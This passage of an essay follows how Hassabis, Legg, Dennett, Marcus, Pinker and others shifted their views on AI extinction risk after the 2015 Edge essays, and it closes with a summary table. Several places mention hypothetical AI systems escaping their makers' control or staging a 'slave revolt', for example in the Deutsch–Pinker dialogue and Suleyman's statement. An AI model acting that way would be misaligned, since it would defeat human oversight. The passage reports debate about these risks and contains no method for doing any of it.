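In 2015 the three DeepMind founders told Edge that reality was less extreme than the doomsday images. But in 2011 one of them, Legg, had called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in an interview with the website LessWrong. Asked for the chance that people would die out within about a year of human-level AI, he replied that it might be 5 per cent or it might be 50. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Hassabis's biographer says that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety before they founded the company. Mallaby also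 argues that each of the big laboratories began with the idea of being safer than the last.

The calm of the joint essay was mostly a matter of tone. Companies write calmly in public, and three authors who must agree on 700 words will leave out whatever one of them dislikes. Their later statements are blunter. In July 2025 Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he wouldn't put a number on the chance of catastrophe, but that it was definitely above zero and probably not negligible. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023) is about whether anyone can contain such technologies, and in December 2025 he said that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might escape its makers' control. Legg has kept his estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

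Dennett did change his emphasis. Two weeks before the statement, he published "The Problem With Counterfeit People" in The Atlantic. "The Problem With Counterfeit People" argued that machines able to pass as people were among the most dangerous artefacts in human history, and that governments should punish their makers as they punish counterfeiters of money. He reasoned that language models exploit our habit of trusting whatever talks like a person, and that a society can't govern itself if it can't tell who is real. This argument is quite close to his 2015 worry about clueless machines with too much authority, and far from the fear of robots taking over. He died in April 2024, never having said that he had been wrong about the urban legend.

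Norvig's current view is harder to determine. His 2015 essay dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he signed the 2023 statement on AI risk. The statement listed names without reasons, so he could have signed it even if he thought the risk was small. That October, he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that the leading language models would one day count as the first examples of artificial general intelligence.

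Schneier also signed, and was surprised by the headlines. He wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that he had read the sentence as putting AI among the risks that deserve serious attention without panic. Counting every signature as support for Bostrom's argument would therefore include at least one person who says he didn't mean it that way.

Marcus stated a change most plainly. In 2015 he told Edge that thinking machines wouldn't arrive any time soon. In March 2023 he wrote in his newsletter that he had begun to worry about AI killing people on a large scale, as Hinton had. His opinion of the technology had hardly improved. He was worried about mediocre, unreliable AI in the hands of millions of people, released by companies that didn't seem to care. He signed the call for a six-month pause and testified to the US Senate that May. He remains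 sceptical about predicted dates for thinking machines.

Gopnik's view has barely changed. In 2015 she preferred to ask whether machines could learn as well as three-year-olds, and at the Connecticut meeting she suggested that there may be a general connection between having a childhood and being intelligent. In 2025 she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are "cultural and social technologies", comparable to writing, print and markets, through which people use what other people know. On this view, it is a mistake to ask when a model will become an agent, because it isn't that kind of thing. This is close to Lanier's view and has the same difficulty with agents that pursue a goal for days.

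### Pinker's partial concession

Pinker has argued the point more often and with more opponents than anyone else on the list. In the summer of 2022 he debated it with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on safety at OpenAI. By Pinker's later account, they mostly argued about whether intelligence is a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through clever people to superintelligence. Pinker held instead that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it learns about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow.

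Pinker kept to this view in late 2023, when he spoke with the physicist David Deutsch, a past winner of Edge's prize, on Joseph Walker's podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker called the paperclip scenario "preposterous" and asked why anybody would want one machine to do everything. Deutsch agreed that runaway self-improvement was implausible, since improving hardware takes experiments. But he disagreed with Pinker about general AI, which he said would be a person. Making it work for us would be slavery, he argued, so the most plausible catastrophe was a slave revolt. Pinker answered with Hume's point that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a machine need not mind being a slave.

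In September 2026 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and published an open letter in the magazine Quillette. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report that relays The Decoder's account, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He still thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he wants careful engineering under independent oversight, with people in control.

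The second admission weakens his earlier case more than the first. Pinker's 2019 chapter relied on people to test a powerful machine before putting it in charge, and it cited the safety culture of advanced societies, which had cut deaths from accidents by more than 95 per cent. If the companies are reckless, that argument loses a premise. He has also changed his position on bioterrorism. In 2019 he listed "bioweapons assembled in teenagers' bedrooms" among the supposed threats that prophets use to sow panic. In 2023 he told Walker that nobody knew whether defenders would outsmart people who engineer a virus with AI, and now he names it as a real danger. He may reply that he changed his mind because the technology changed, which would be reasonable, but the people he mocked had asked everyone to prepare for such a change.

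In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander writes that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would progress further, and that he was wrong each time. In 2022 they argued about a puzzle that GPT-3 had failed. Someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model has to say how many there are. Alexander bet that larger models would solve it and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved it.

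To support treating intelligence as a single quantity, Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also recalls a 2017 parody paper, which argues that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person. The parody is a fair criticism of the vaguer versions of Pinker's argument, but it doesn't settle how much a very clever machine could do before it had to stop and run an experiment, a question Dietterich and Deutsch also raised. Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 per cent, so he is not a neutral judge of Pinker's record.

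### How far they moved

| Participant | Position in 2014–15 | Latest stated position | May 2023 statement | Reason given for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Wrong objectives could end in disaster; don't regulate basic research | Same danger; no superintelligence until it is shown to be safe (2025) | Signed | Developers are racing ahead without solving the problem |
| Harris | Superhuman AI is likely and dangerous | Same | Signed | No change |
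| Hassabis | Doomsday images are exaggerated | Risk is above zero and probably not negligible (2025) | Signed | None; concerned before 2015 |
| Legg | Same joint essay | Even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | Signed | None; named AI his top risk in 2011 |
| Suleyman | Same joint essay | Would stop work on a system that might run away (2025) | Signed | None; worried about containment for years |
| Dennett | Robot takeover is an urban legend | Counterfeit people threaten freedom (2023) | Signed | Language models exploit our trust |
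| Norvig | AI is a tool; no intelligence explosion | General AI has in a sense arrived (2023) | Signed | None printed with his name |
| Marcus | Thinking machines are not coming soon | Still not soon, but careless use of weak AI is dangerous | Did not sign | Reckless releases by AI companies |
| Gopnik | Machines learn less well than small children | Models are cultural technologies, like print (2025) | Did not sign | No change |
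| Pinker | Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate | Extinction exaggerated; bioterrorism, hacking and loose agents are real risks (2026) | Did not sign | Models proved abler and companies more reckless than he expected |

Three of the ten people in the table, Dennett, Marcus and Pinker, became more worried than they were in their Edge essays and gave reasons that anyone can check. Norvig may also have become more worried. Russell still sees the same problem but now proposes a stricter remedy, and none of the ten became less worried. They are prominent people who kept talking about AI, so they are a poor sample of the 186 answers, since many contributors never returned to the subject. Of the participants not in the table, Lanier no longer calls the fear of algorithms a distraction, while Brooks still scores his own predictions and still expects human-level AI to be very far off.

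None of the three whose views changed accepted all of Bostrom's argument. In 2015 Pinker and Dennett had rejected the idea that ambitious robots would take over, and neither retracted that. Instead, they came to fear things that AI systems and AI companies had begun to do. Marcus and Pinker both blame the companies, and in 2015 hardly any respondent had written about how AI companies would behave under competition.

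No one in the table cites an Edge essay as a reason. They cite GPT-4, a careless product launch, or one another's blogs. When Pinker gave Alexander a list of his past arguments, he singled out his exchange with Aaronson, in which each man had to answer the other. The annual question was not designed for contributors to do that. Russell's reply to Lanier, the one Edge text that visibly had an influence afterwards, was written after he had read what the others said.
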